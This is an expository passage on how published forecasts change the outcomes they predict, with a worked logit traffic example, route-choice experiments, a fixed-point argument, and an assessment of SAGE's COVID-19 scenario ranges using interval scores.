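In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a warning of traffic on the motorway sends everyone to the side road and leaves the motorway clear.

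In work published in 2002, Dirk Helbing, Martin Schönhof and Daniel Kern had people choose repeatedly between two options, like drivers choosing a route, with payoffs that depended on how many others chose the same one. When participants had only general information, their choices were volatile and they earned far less than they could have. The researchers then worked out how separate recommendations for each driver could reduce the overreaction.

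More information does not always make matters worse. In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Reinhard Selten and colleagues had groups of 18 people choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. On average, the groups came very close to having 12 people on the main road and 6 on the side road, the split at which nobody gains by switching, though the numbers fluctuated to the end. People who learned the travel times on both roads switched less often than those who learned only their own.

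Pentland, Fefferman and Evans (2025), in *Future Directions Workshop on Causal Prediction of Human System Dynamics*, list this feedback among the field's basic unsolved problems and ask what happens when prediction becomes the main cause of events. Economists had partly answered this question in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, showed that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it, provided the forecaster publishes a number that takes the reaction into account.

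The toy example with 1,000 drivers shows how. Suppose a road authority announces how many cars will take the motorway, and drivers respond by the logit rule with $\beta = 0.5$ per minute. If the authority announces $a$ cars, the motorway's expected time differs from the side road's by $(a-625)/25$ minutes, so the number who take it is

$$R(a) = \frac{1000}{1+e^{(a-625)/50}}.$$

| Cars announced for the motorway | Cars that then take it |
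| --- | --- |
| 500 | 924 |
| 600 | 622 |
| 604 | 603 |
| 625 | 500 |
| 700 | 182 |

An announcement of about 604 comes true. A forecast that comes true must exist whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in behaviour. As the announcement rises from 0 to 1,000, the result starts above it and ends below it, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. Simon relied on a general version of this fact, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

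If every driver takes the faster road, as in the original toy model, the reaction does jump at 625. Any announcement below 625 fills the motorway and any above 625 empties it, so no announcement above or below 625 can come true.

The forecaster also has to know how strongly drivers react to the forecast. If the authority announces 604 cars but drivers respond half as sharply as it thinks, only about 552 take the motorway. Correcting the forecast by trial and error can make it less accurate. If the authority announces 500 cars, sees 924 and announces 924 the next day, only two or three cars will take the motorway.

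When people follow the crowd, several different forecasts may come true if published. Suppose users of the two messaging apps treat a published forecast as they treated the three people they asked, so that a forecast share $f$ for app A produces an actual share of $3f^2-2f^3$. Forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 per cent would then all be correct, and the publisher would determine the outcome by choosing among them. An accurate public forecast is therefore mathematically possible, but publishing it may not be fair.

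What-if statements are less exposed to this problem, because a government that reacts to a warning changes the conditions the statement assumed without making the statement false. Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths is a clear example. Reactions still matter when the statement concerns a policy that people will hear about, because they may act before the policy begins or ignore it afterwards. The analyst then has to model their response, which is often the least well-measured part of the model.

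### Ranges too wide to be wrong

In July 2021, before England lifted most of its restrictions, the British government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) published scenarios in which daily hospital admissions peaked at between 100 and 10,000. The actual peak was about 1,000. Streicher and colleagues object that no hospital can plan with such a range, and that preparing for the highest figure, as SAGE advised, would have meant 9,000 unneeded beds.

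Even a wide range can miss the outcome. In December 2021 SAGE projected that daily deaths from Omicron in England would peak at 600 to 6,000 if the government did not significantly tighten restrictions. The government did not, and daily deaths peaked at 202. Streicher and colleagues treat the projection as a failed forecast because the government followed the policy in the scenario. That is fair as far as policy goes, but people's voluntary caution and the variant's severity also affected the outcome. Nobody can say how much of the error each explains without rerunning the models.

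Scoring rules can stop forecasters from hiding behind width. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with 95 per cent probability, the interval score is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which it misses:

$$(u-l) + 40\,\max(l-y,\ y-u,\ 0).$$

A lower score is better. If there are 1,000 admissions, the range from 100 to 10,000, treated as a 95 per cent range, scores 9,900 even though it contains the answer. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores 1,000. A range of 1,100 to 1,500 misses by 100 and scores 4,400, which is still better than the widest range. The hub's evaluators averaged such scores over many ranges, so assuming no change, with its wide ranges, did not automatically score best.

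Checking a range against simpler evidence can also narrow it before anyone relies on it. Streicher and colleagues note that the top of SAGE's December range, combined with 10,000 admissions a day, implied that 60 per cent of hospital patients would die. That share had been 43 per cent in England's first wave and had fallen to 16 per cent by the Delta wave, and it turned out to be 10 per cent. At the time, Streicher and colleagues had calculated a worst case equivalent to 295 deaths a day in England by scaling up recorded deaths from Gauteng, the South African province around Johannesburg, where the wave had already peaked.

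Their estimate was much closer than SAGE's, but it is one success, reported by the people who made it. It also depended on another country having had the wave first, so it could not have been made in July. Without such evidence, forecasters may have to give a wide range to be honest about the uncertainty. Whether a wide range is useful depends on the decision. A range of 100 to 10,000 admissions gives little help in choosing how many beds to open, but it may be enough for deciding whether to keep ready a second ward that costs little and takes months to build.
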